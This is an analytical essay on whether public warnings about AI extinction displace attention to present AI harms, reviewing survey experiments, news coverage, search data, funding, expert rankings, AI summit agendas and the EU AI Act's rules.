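People can find a message compelling and still do nothing. Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment on whether frightening or hopeful articles do more to increase support for regulation and interest in learning more. Roniger ran the study for a master's dissertation at Oxford, with a grant from Lightspeed Grants, and randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles said that future AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

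The frightening article raised perceived existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk extremely high on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was two-thirds smaller than in the control group. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

But greater fear did not produce greater support for every policy. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator. Support was highest among people who had read the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Roniger attributes the higher support to readers finding the hopeful article more credible and having more confidence that regulation would work. The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would seek information or start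 a conversation about the risks.

Roniger says the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that it used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. Roniger is reluctant to base firm recommendations on the study. For testing the distraction argument, the main weakness is that participants answered no questions about bias, deepfakes or jobs. A federal regulator could deal with those harms as well as catastrophe, so support for a regulator doesn't show which work people would want it to do first.

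Warnings about ordinary harms can also fail to change what people want from government. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults to test whether people care more about job loss when it seems closer, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). Each of three groups read one date, 2026, 2030 or 2060, for the arrival of AI able to replace workers in many professions, and a control group read no date.

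Shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that reading any forecast made people somewhat more worried about technological unemployment but did not change the policies they supported. Considered separately, only the 2060 group was significantly more worried than the control group, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers thought a distant date might have seemed more believable.

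If people don't ask for new policies even when told that AI may soon take their jobs, remoteness can't fully explain the weak political response to extinction warnings. However, the experiment is old for this subject. Its participants read about 2026 as a future date, and judging by Saad's figures, workers seem to have become more anxious since. Participants might be more willing to act if the experiment were repeated now.

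The best evidence on whether worry leads to action comes from *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about how AI and automation would affect the economy, while others read no statement.

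In the group that read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The balanced statement raised support for intervention by 4 points but reduced willingness to sign by 3.5 points.

Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition on Change.org, but only about 3% did. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 people again about two months later, they found no lasting effect of the statements on policy views. The effect of a single message about extinction may fade as quickly as that of a single message about jobs, and a temporary distraction would matter little for laws that take years to pass. But people hear real warnings repeatedly, and none of these studies tested repeated messages.

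### The missing experiment

To find out whether extinction warnings lower the political priority of present harms, researchers would have to combine features that these studies have separately: random assignment, repeated messages, a choice that requires participants to give something up, and a follow-up measurement. Hoes and Gilardi's unreported rankings could provide only part of this evidence, because their participants read the headlines just once.

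In a suitable experiment, everyone in four groups would read 20 news stories over four weeks. The first group would read only stories unrelated to AI, some of them alarming. The second would read ten stories on present AI harms and ten of the unrelated ones, the third ten on human extinction from AI and ten unrelated, and the fourth ten on present harms and ten on extinction. Because everyone would read the same number of stories, neither that number nor tiredness could explain a difference between groups.

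Afterwards each person would divide $100 of public money among present AI harms, risks from frontier models, and causes unrelated to AI, such as health care and policing. The unrelated causes are essential because if the only options were the two kinds of AI risk, every extra dollar for one would have to come from the other, and the researchers would have built crowding out into the question.

With invented numbers, the average results might look like this:

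| Stories read | Present AI harms | Frontier risks | Causes unrelated to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated only | $10 | $5 | $85 |
| Present harms and unrelated | $16 | $5 | $79 |
| Extinction and unrelated | $11 | $12 | $77 |
| Present harms and extinction | $14 | $12 | $74 |

How extinction stories affect spending on present harms depends on what people would have read instead. A defender of the warnings could cite the rise from $10 to $11 when extinction stories replaced unrelated news. A critic could cite the fall from $16 to $14 when people who were reading about present harms also read extinction stories, or the fall from $16 to $11 when extinction stories replaced the stories on present harms. All three comparisons are correct, and the experiment needs all four groups to make them.

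The table would also show where the money came from. In this example, adding extinction stories for readers of stories on present harms raised spending on frontier risks by $7. Of that, $2 came from present harms and $5 from unrelated causes, so there is some crowding out, but most of the new money comes from outside AI.

A second task could come closer to what legislators do. Participants would rank eight bills, knowing that the legislature had time to pass only three. Two bills might cover hiring software and police use of facial recognition, two might cover the testing of frontier models, and the other four might cover subjects such as rent or prescription prices. The researchers would record how often each bill reached the top three. They would have to fix and publish the list before starting, because the AI Policy Institute's data centre questions show how much changing the alternatives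 can alter the answer.

To measure behaviour as well as stated preferences, the researchers could give each participant a few dollars to donate to real organisations working on these subjects. They could also offer real petitions, as Battiston and colleagues did, and repeat all the tasks two months after the last story.

Such a study would be large but feasible. Suppose the amount people give to present harms has a standard deviation of about $20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a $2 difference between two groups at the usual 0.05 threshold, researchers would need about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 2², or roughly 1,570, people in each group. Four groups would require about 6,300 people who finish the study. If only 26% of recruits finished, which is the ratio of Battiston and colleagues' second sample to their first, the researchers would have to recruit about 24,000. Having everyone also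 divide the money before the first story would cut both numbers roughly in half if the two answers had a correlation of about 0.7.

Senior congressional staff would also be useful participants because they help decide which bills get a hearing, and Punchbowl News already surveys them. There are too few of them for the study to detect a $2 difference, but a smaller version with staff from Congress and the state legislatures could show whether a month of extinction stories moved the hiring bill out of their top three.

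## News coverage, funding, research and summits

If talk of AI catastrophe crowds out attention to present harms, the effect should be easiest to find in news bulletins, grant budgets and summit agendas, where limited time or money means some topics must be left out.

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* (1992), the communication researcher Jian-Hua Zhu proposed a zero-sum theory of news agendas, in which the media and the public have room for only a few issues at a time, so one issue can gain attention only if others lose it. Zhu tested the theory on three issues that competed for Americans' attention in 1990 and 1991: the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession.

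Even if the theory is right, a story about extinction need not displace a story about biased software. An American network's evening newscast has about 22 minutes of news. Suppose present AI harms get an average of 20 seconds a night, and the editors add a three-minute item on extinction. If they shorten everything else proportionally, coverage of present harms loses 20 × 3 ÷ 22, or just under three seconds. If they think one AI story a night is enough, it loses all 20 seconds. The distraction argument is therefore strongest for newsrooms that treat AI as a single subject, with one slot in the bulletin or one reporter to cover it.

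### What the news has covered

The largest count of AI harms in the news found far more coverage of jobs, deception and bias than of extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles that reported negative effects of AI, drawn from 27 countries and published between January 2022 and October 2024. One article could mention several harms.

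| Harm | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including job loss | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Effects on users' minds, such as over-reliance | 14.2% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

GPT-4o, a language model, sorted the harms into categories. Of the 1,060 harms that the researchers also sorted by hand, it put about 15% in a category that was plainly wrong. The researchers reported only the broad categories in which it had found at least 70% of the examples that people found. If it missed 30% of the existential examples and never applied that label wrongly, the true share would be about 10.3% (7.24 ÷ 0.7), still well below half the share for economic harm.

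Catastrophic risk probably got more coverage than the existential figure suggests, because the researchers counted instructions for making biological or chemical weapons as unsafe content. They also could not collect most of the articles they identified, often because of paywalls. If paywalled newspapers, which officials may well read, wrote more about extinction than free ones, the count would miss it.

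Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same team, found that right-leaning American outlets put most emphasis on malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones put most on socioeconomic and environmental risks. An outlet's politics may therefore affect which present harms it covers, regardless of how much people discuss extinction.

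These shares make it hard to believe that talk of extinction has taken over news about AI. They can't rule out displacement, though, because they combine almost three years of coverage. If stories on bias fell by half in the weeks after the open letters of 2023 and then recovered, the totals would hardly show it.

Two other studies compared coverage before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, had two people read 400 sentences that used the language of danger, half from news stories published before the release and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other reader's figures were similar. Much of the increase came from specific present harms such as fraud and abuse, along with a vaguer general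 worry.

The other study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), looked at opinion pages, where space is limited. It covered 74 articles about AI that leading Swedish newspapers published up to October 2023. The main argument concerned short-term risks in 31 articles and long-term or existential risks in 11, while the other 32 made no argument about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but articles on short-term risks increased more.

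The Swedish sample is small enough for one person to affect the result, because a single mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term articles. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, had also co-written an article in February 2023 whose headline said that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems. A colleague coded that article in her place. The team's figures don't support the headline, at least for the pages on which it appeared.

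A gloomy tone in AI coverage can also come from journalism in general. Piper and Pearman (*The Many Morals of AI*, 2026) used language models to extract the moral of thousands of AI stories from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were 15 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to five points once they allowed for how negative the stories were overall, and North American news on other subjects was more negative too. The words that most distinguished the North American morals included "exploitation", "greed" and "bias", which suggest concern about companies and unfairness at least as much as about extinction.

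### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues, who tested campaign messages about AI, also compared worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, but remained very low. The Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect on them.

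Searches for "AI suicide" jumped when the press reported the deaths of people who had confided in chatbots. The reports included those on a man in Belgium in 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in 2024 and 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. The 2025 jump was far larger than any for "AI extinction", and it coincided with a smaller rise in searches for that term and the first noticeable interest in "AI regulation". That month, attention to a present harm seems to have spread to the other subjects instead of taking attention away from them.

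The comparison could understate interest in extinction, because someone afraid of it may be more likely to type "will AI kill us" than "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues are also advocates, and the chart supports their case. Still, a sudden event seems to matter more than a warning, and most of the sudden events so far have been present harms.

### The wave of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 provided the best opportunity to test for displacement in the news. His post had 104 million views by the following day, according to a personal newsletter (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). On 9 September,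 the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, and Hinton called it "not unreasonable", according to Ball.

The story lasted well beyond a day. In the middle of the month it was the "consensus top story" on the evening news of ABC, NBC and CBS, according to Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, published by the conservative media critics NewsBusters. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, complained that the press had spent weeks on doomsday claims, even though the hasty adoption of poor AI could itself kill people on a large scale. Both writers disliked the coverage and may have exaggerated its volume, but they agree that it was heavy.

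Coxon chose when to resign, so the surge in extinction coverage was not caused by a fall in wrongful arrests or layoffs, which makes it a useful natural experiment. If coverage of extinction displaces coverage of present harms, stories about jobs, bias and child safety should have become rarer in the second and third weeks of September. Nobody appears to have published a count of those stories, so the best available test of the airtime claim still has no result.

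A good count would compare each outlet's coverage with its own coverage in August and with that of outlets that largely ignored Coxon. It would track the three harms separately, because a surge of interest in AI might increase coverage of job loss while coverage of bias fell. It should also continue into October, because an editor who postpones a report on hiring software for two weeks does less damage than one who drops it.

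According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates of both parties in the midterm elections of 3 November campaigned on present concerns, including job losses, children's use of chatbots and the electricity bills that voters blame on data centres. The elections came eight weeks after the biggest wave of extinction coverage so far. Because candidates have strong reason to follow the public's attention, their choice of issues suggests that this coverage had not crowded out present concerns.

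Candidates had probably chosen many of these themes before September, so the campaign can't show that the wave had no effect. It does show that talk of extinction had not pushed present harms out of politics. But WilmerHale's list leaves out biased decisions and police use of facial recognition. In an election campaign, cases like Angela Lipps's may have lost less attention to warnings of extinction than to electricity bills, which affect far more voters.

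### Five indicators from 2023

People had also looked for signs that talk of catastrophe was displacing attention to present harms after the first wave of warnings. By the end of 2023, five indicators were available, and none showed a large displacement.

Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed present harms, even though he signed it at the height of concern about extinction. Members of Congress had also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is evidence only about the politics of 2023.

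Google searches were another measure of interest. After the surge of extinction talk, search interest in "algorithmic bias" was half a standard deviation higher than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the surge, and interest in "AI ethics" was a full standard deviation higher. (A standard deviation measures how much interest usually varies.) Interest in "lethal autonomous weapons" fell by half a standard deviation.

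Interest in AI of every kind was growing, so a rise alone proves little. In a simple statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI, one standard deviation more search interest in existential risk was associated with 0.3 standard deviations more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and 0.4 more in Emily M. Bender. It was also associated with 0.1 less interest in "AI ethics" and 0.3 less in "copyright", a term that covers much besides AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model works only if nothing else affected both kinds of search at once, and a big news event could have done so. The later data from Trippenbach and colleagues run to 2025 but cover different search terms.

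Follower counts on Twitter, now X, supported the same conclusion. Critics of extinction warnings, including Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, gained followers faster during and after the surge than before it. The warnings may have helped them by giving journalists a reason to look for someone who disagreed. But a critic who becomes famous for rejecting extinction warnings does not necessarily draw more attention to wage theft. This indicator is hard to update because many researchers have since left X.

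Environmental politics offers a parallel. Air pollution contributes to about one death in ten worldwide, yet climate change, a larger and more distant danger, gets much of the attention. The share of deaths due to air pollution has still fallen in high-income and middle-income countries over the past three decades. Santosh Harish, who works on air quality, thinks rich countries turned to the climate after they had got air pollution under control. The air might have become even cleaner if climate change had drawn less attention, so the parallel shows only that concern about a distant danger need not stop progress on a nearer one.

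The remaining indicator was money, for which the record is more detailed.

### Who pays for the work

Two large American charities, the Ford and MacArthur foundations, gave more money per year to groups working on present harms after the warnings of 2023 than before them, at least where the two periods can be compared:

| Funder and recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years ($0.11 million a year) | $1.33 million over three years ($0.44 million a year) |
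| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1.00 million over three years ($0.33 million a year) | $1.10 million over two years ($0.55 million a year) |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $0.20 million over two years ($0.10 million a year) | $0.35 million over two years ($0.18 million a year) |

Ford made its 2023 grants in August, three months after the extinction statement. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford's staff may have settled on these sums before the warnings could influence their decision.

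On 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, but set no timetable. In October 2025 ten foundations, including several from the earlier group, announced the Humanity AI coalition and committed $500 million over five years. The coalition's subjects include democracy, education, culture and work.

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, has been the largest funder of work on AI catastrophe. It spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to Stephen McAleese's tally in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. In early 2025, it offered another $40 million in a single call for technical safety research.

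Humanity AI's pledge comes to $100 million a year, about twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. The comparison is rough because the years differ, the coalition covers very broad subjects, and some members might have spent part of the money on those subjects anyway. Still, the pledge does not fit the idea that funders have abandoned present harms.

There is also little sign that one side's money came from the other. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who also fund global health and farm animal welfare. If they had never heard that AI might cause human extinction, they would probably have given more of the money to those causes than to the Algorithmic Justice League. The extinction warnings may even have helped the Ford and MacArthur foundations' grantees, if the foundations wanted to counter those warnings.

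Researchers' time is harder to track than grants. A doctoral student who takes a fellowship in AI safety might otherwise have studied fairness in lending, and that loss would not appear in any foundation's accounts. To measure such losses, someone would have to ask new safety researchers what they would have worked on otherwise, or follow graduates of the same departments over several years.

### What 272 experts chose

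If catastrophe had taken over the field, experts on AI risk should name little else when they have to choose their main concerns. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025 to pick, from a list of 24 risks, the three they were most concerned would cause harm in the next five years. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

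| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Concentration of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.6% |

If the experts had chosen at random, 12.5% of them would have put each risk in their top three. Even the leading concern got only about twice that share. Catastrophic dangers top the list, but disinformation, which is already happening, is close behind.

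The experts also estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies did nothing new. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even with sensible precautions, the chance stayed above 10% for inequality and unemployment and for environmental damage. Many of these experts evidently don't see a sharp line between present harms and catastrophes, which fits Kasirzadeh's view that such harms can build up into a catastrophe.

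People who answer surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The experts judged severity only for risks they knew about, though all could choose from the full list of concerns. Saeri and colleagues surveyed them only once, so the results can't show whether discrimination would have ranked higher before 2023. They do show that experts' concerns were spread widely two years after the warnings became prominent.

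### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments gave catastrophe clear priority at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and the fourth dealt with effects on society, including elections, bias and human rights.

The British organisers said they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or automation, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. That is a reasonable division of labour if those bodies and governments do the work. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals objected in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, which called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the communities and workers AI affects most. This is one of the better examples of displaced expertise,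 because places at the summit were limited and company executives had some of them. But without fear of catastrophe, there would probably have been no summit for the unions to attend.

The agenda then moved away from catastrophe, as the summits' names suggest:

| Summit | Main subjects |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse, unpredictable advances, loss of control, effects on society |
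| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Skills, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience, access to computing and data, economic development |

Present harms gained some attention when the summits moved away from catastrophe, as they should have if catastrophe had been crowding them out. Work became a main theme in Paris, and inclusion in New Delhi. But economic growth gained at least as much. In Paris the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against heavy regulation. The US and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. A government that sees AI mainly as a source of growth has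 reason to resist rules on hiring software as well as on frontier models.

### Safety becomes security

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on "bias or freedom of speech". The US institute dropped "safety" from its name a few months later.

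For critics of extinction warnings, this is unusually explicit evidence. An official body named a present harm and said it would not work on it, so that it could concentrate on "the most serious risks". The institute was also created because of the alarm of 2023. A critic could fairly say that once a government ranks risks by their worst possible outcome, biased lending software will always come near the bottom.

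But the timing suggests a different cause. Concern about extinction had most influence on British policy in 2023, when Sunak warned about it in public, yet one of the four roundtables that year still covered bias. The government ruled out work on bias 15 months later, when it removed "safety" from the institute's name and promised that AI would bring growth. It was also seeking good relations with a Trump administration that was hostile to such work. The list of priorities also fits national security better than extinction, since it includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, so the change brought more attention to some present harms.

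The amount of bias research the institute gave up is also uncertain. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work would not change. If he was right, the announcement mostly described what the institute was already doing, and little was lost. The institute's staff lists and project budgets from before and after February 2025 would show how much bias research it gave up and what replaced it. If researchers moved from bias to loss of control, talk of catastrophe would be partly to blame, whereas a move to fraud and cyberattacks would suggest that security concerns were the cause.

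## How the EU AI Act divides its rules

The European Union's AI Act began in 2021 as a law almost entirely about present harms, and lawmakers added a chapter on the most capable models while extinction warnings were in the news. If talk of catastrophe crowds out rules on present harms, the rest of the Act should show signs of it, either in the changes lawmakers made when they added that chapter or in their 2026 amendments.

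### What the Act covers

The strictest rules in the Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), are bans. *AI Act*, an online overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive, lists nine prohibited practices. They include social scoring, software that predicts whether a particular person will commit a crime, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and (with exceptions) live facial recognition by police in public places. All nine are present harms. Another ban covers building a facial recognition database by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet, which is one way a social media photo like Angela Lipps's can end up in a police search.

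High-risk AI systems are legal but heavily regulated. The category covers a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, assessing people's credit and identifying them by their faces. It also covers AI that serves as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Makers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Organisations that use them have duties too. For instance, police may not rely solely on a face match from recorded images to make a decision that harms someone's legal position. Most of these rules concern present harms, but the list also includes safety components of critical infrastructure, where a failure could be catastrophic.

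The transparency rules deal with deception. Companies must tell people when they are talking to an AI system, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally label it.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an annotated text of the law, lists what all providers of these models must do: document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, publish a summary of the training content, and give companies that build on the model enough information to meet their own legal duties. That information can help a maker of hiring software comply with the high-risk rules.

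The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Its definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, can spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may come from the models' reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right, so the rules for these models, as written, cover present harms as well as catastrophes.

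The law identifies these models partly by the computing power used to train them. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model that took less computing but has equivalent capabilities or impact. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes that the threshold is under review. It also says that a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that threshold.

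A system is on the high-risk list because of what people use it for, whereas the computing threshold depends on how much computing companies used to train a model. A simple program that rejects job applicants is on the list even if it took very little computing to make. If a recruiter's software runs on a frontier model, one set of rules can apply to the software and the other to the model. This design does not force regulators to choose between addressing present harms and addressing catastrophic risk.

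### Articles, firms and fines

The column on kinds of risk in this comparison is a judgement, since the Act doesn't use those terms.

| Part of the Act | Kind of risk | Articles | Who must comply | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Present harms | 1 | Anyone who sells or uses such a system | To refrain | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| High-risk systems | Mostly present harms | 44 | Makers and users of AI in the listed areas and products | Risk management, bias checks, records, human oversight | €15 million or 3% |
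| Transparency | Present harms | 1 | Makers and users of chatbots, deepfakes and similar systems | Disclosure and labelling | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models | Mostly present harms | 2 | All providers of such models | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Both | 3 | A few providers | Notifying the Commission, reducing risks, reporting incidents, cybersecurity | €15 million or 3% |

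One further article, on codes of practice, serves both tiers of general-purpose models.

By this count, the Act has 46 articles on banned practices, high-risk systems and transparency, and only three on systemic risk. These figures are a poor measure of attention because articles vary enormously in what they contain, though a defender of extinction warnings could cite them as proof that catastrophe has crowded out nothing. One article contains all nine bans, which carry the highest fines. Half of the 44 articles on high-risk systems deal with testing bodies, technical standards, certificates and registration, and contain no rules on how a bank or an employer must treat people.

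The count also excludes rules on general-purpose models elsewhere in the Act, including seven articles on how the Commission supervises their providers and one on fines. It leaves out the Code of Practice, in which experts expanded a single article on systemic risk into a long chapter of detailed commitments. An article also counts the same whether it applies today or in two years.

The systemic-risk duties concern only a "small number of providers", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The high-risk rules reach far more organisations, because a supermarket chain that buys software to sort job applications has duties as well as the company that wrote it. No comparable count of those organisations seems to exist.

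A regulator can pay closer attention to each firm when it oversees fewer of them. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, holds regular technical discussions with the developers of the most advanced models. No regulator could hold such discussions with every employer that uses a hiring program.

The maximum fines differ less than the article counts. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum for general-purpose providers at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The high-risk rules use the same figures, but small firms that break them face the lower amount. A small maker of hiring software with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined up to €300,000, and a frontier developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. Relative to a company's size, the law punishes both kinds of breach equally, and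 it punishes the worst present harms more severely than either.

### What lawmakers changed in 2023

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no chapter on general-purpose models. European Sources Online gives the dates of the later steps. The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament agreed its position on 14 June 2023, two weeks after the one-sentence extinction statement. Negotiators for both reached a deal on 9 December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

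The Council's text already contained some rules on general-purpose AI, so the idea of regulating it came before the warnings of 2023. Negotiators added the systemic-risk tier in the final months, and the warnings probably had more influence on it.

The final Act was in most respects stronger on present harms than the proposal, which suggests that the new chapter did not displace rules on them. The final Act banned eight practices, up from four in the proposal, with additions including emotion recognition at work and the scraping of facial images. Lawmakers also required public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The chapter on high-risk systems stayed about the same length.

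Lawmakers did narrow the chapter on high-risk systems in one important way. Under the proposal, every system with a listed use counted as high-risk. The final Act lets a provider exempt a system if it concludes and documents that the system poses no significant risk. This could let some biased software escape the rules. But the Council had included a similar exemption in its December 2022 text, so the extinction warnings of 2023 can't have prompted it.

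Negotiating time is a better place to look for crowding out, because it was fixed. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models that underlie chatbots, and the issue became one of the main obstacles to a deal. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the eventual compromise hard-won.

The most plausible loss is a full ban on live facial recognition in public places. Parliament wanted one, but the final Act lets police use the technology in some cases, such as the search for a missing person. With more time, Parliament's negotiators might have held out longer, but they might still have lost, since member governments wanted these powers for their police and the 2021 proposal already included exceptions. The dates and the final text aren't enough to show whether more time would have changed the outcome. That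 would take the agendas of the last meetings, the drafts circulated between them, and interviews with negotiators who could name a point they gave up because time had run out.

The dispute over general-purpose models may also have helped the rest of the Act, because companies and governments that put their effort into fighting one chapter would have had less left to fight the others. Lobbying records might show whether that happened.

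### Which risks the Code of Practice names

The Act's systemic-risk duties are short and general, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice to explain how companies can fulfil them. It published the Code on 10 July 2025, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

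The distraction argument came up at once. In December 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, told the drafters that their list of systemic risks neglected current, evidenced risks to fundamental rights in favour of "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). The group could point to the Act for support, because one of its introductory recitals gives harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples of harms these models might cause, as CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) noted.

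The third draft went further in the direction the group disliked, moving discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), campaign groups protested that fundamental rights were now listed only for information. They added that the draft departed from the international scientific report on advanced AI, which covered such risks. Yoshua Bengio, who led that report, also chaired one of the working groups on the Code's safety chapter.

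The final version restored some of what the draft had removed. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe how a company must identify the systemic risks of its model:

1. It lists the risks that the model could pose, starting from broad types that the Code sets out in an appendix. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), these types include risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society.
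2. It examines the nature and sources of each risk on its list.
3. It decides which of them are systemic for this model.
4. It adds four risks that it must assess in every case. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

For each remaining risk, the company must then develop scenarios, test the model, judge whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't.

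Suppose recruiters use a company's model to compare job applicants. The company must consider discrimination in the first step, although the third draft had made this optional. But it could decide in the third step that the risk is not systemic, perhaps because the unfairness comes from the recruiters' software and not from the model's unusual capabilities. Biological weapons are one of four risks that the company must treat as systemic. Three of the four are plainly catastrophic, while the other, manipulation, is partly a present harm.

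This is the strongest evidence of displacement in the history of the Act. Lawmakers had told the drafters that bias was part of the subject, but the drafters ranked it below loss of control on the same list. The campaigners' complaint was therefore more specific than most versions of the distraction argument, because they could say which risk was moved, in which document and in which month.

The reason for the move is less clear. Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal, not optional* reports an unnamed participant's view that the drafters had to ask less of AI companies so Europe would not miss out on innovation, and presents the optional list as a result, which would make competitiveness the cause. The Act's definition of systemic risk also contributed, since it covers only dangers specific to very capable models. Only a highly capable model could give much help to someone designing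 a pathogen, but weak models can be biased too. However, lawmakers wrote that definition in late 2023, when concern about catastrophe was high.

The drafters could reply that bias has its own, longer chapter in the Act. Samwald and colleagues say the Code's safety chapter is one part of a wider body of EU law and applies to models, not to the systems that other companies build with them. At Bletchley, British officials gave much the same reason for leaving bias to other bodies. It is a good reason only while the other rules are in effect, and the EU postponed them in 2026.

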